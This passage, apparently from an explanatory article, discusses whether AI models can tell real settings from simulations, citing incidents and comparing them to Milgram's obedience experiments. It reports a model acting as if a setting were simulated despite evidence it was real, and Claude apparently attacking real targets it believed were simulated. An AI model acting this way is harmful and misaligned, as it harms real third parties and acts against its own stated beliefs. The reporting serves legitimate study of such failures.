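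These incidents show that a model can have good evidence that something is real, say so when asked, and still act as if it weren't. They don't show that models in general can't tell real settings from simulated ones, and they don't settle what Mythos 5 believed. In July, Anthropic said Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company later said it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote.

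It is also unclear whether people would do better. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, participants were told they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. When Milgram asked them afterwards, just over half said they had fully believed the shocks were real. Some of the rest may have continued because they had doubts at the time, and some may have invented their doubts later as an excuse.
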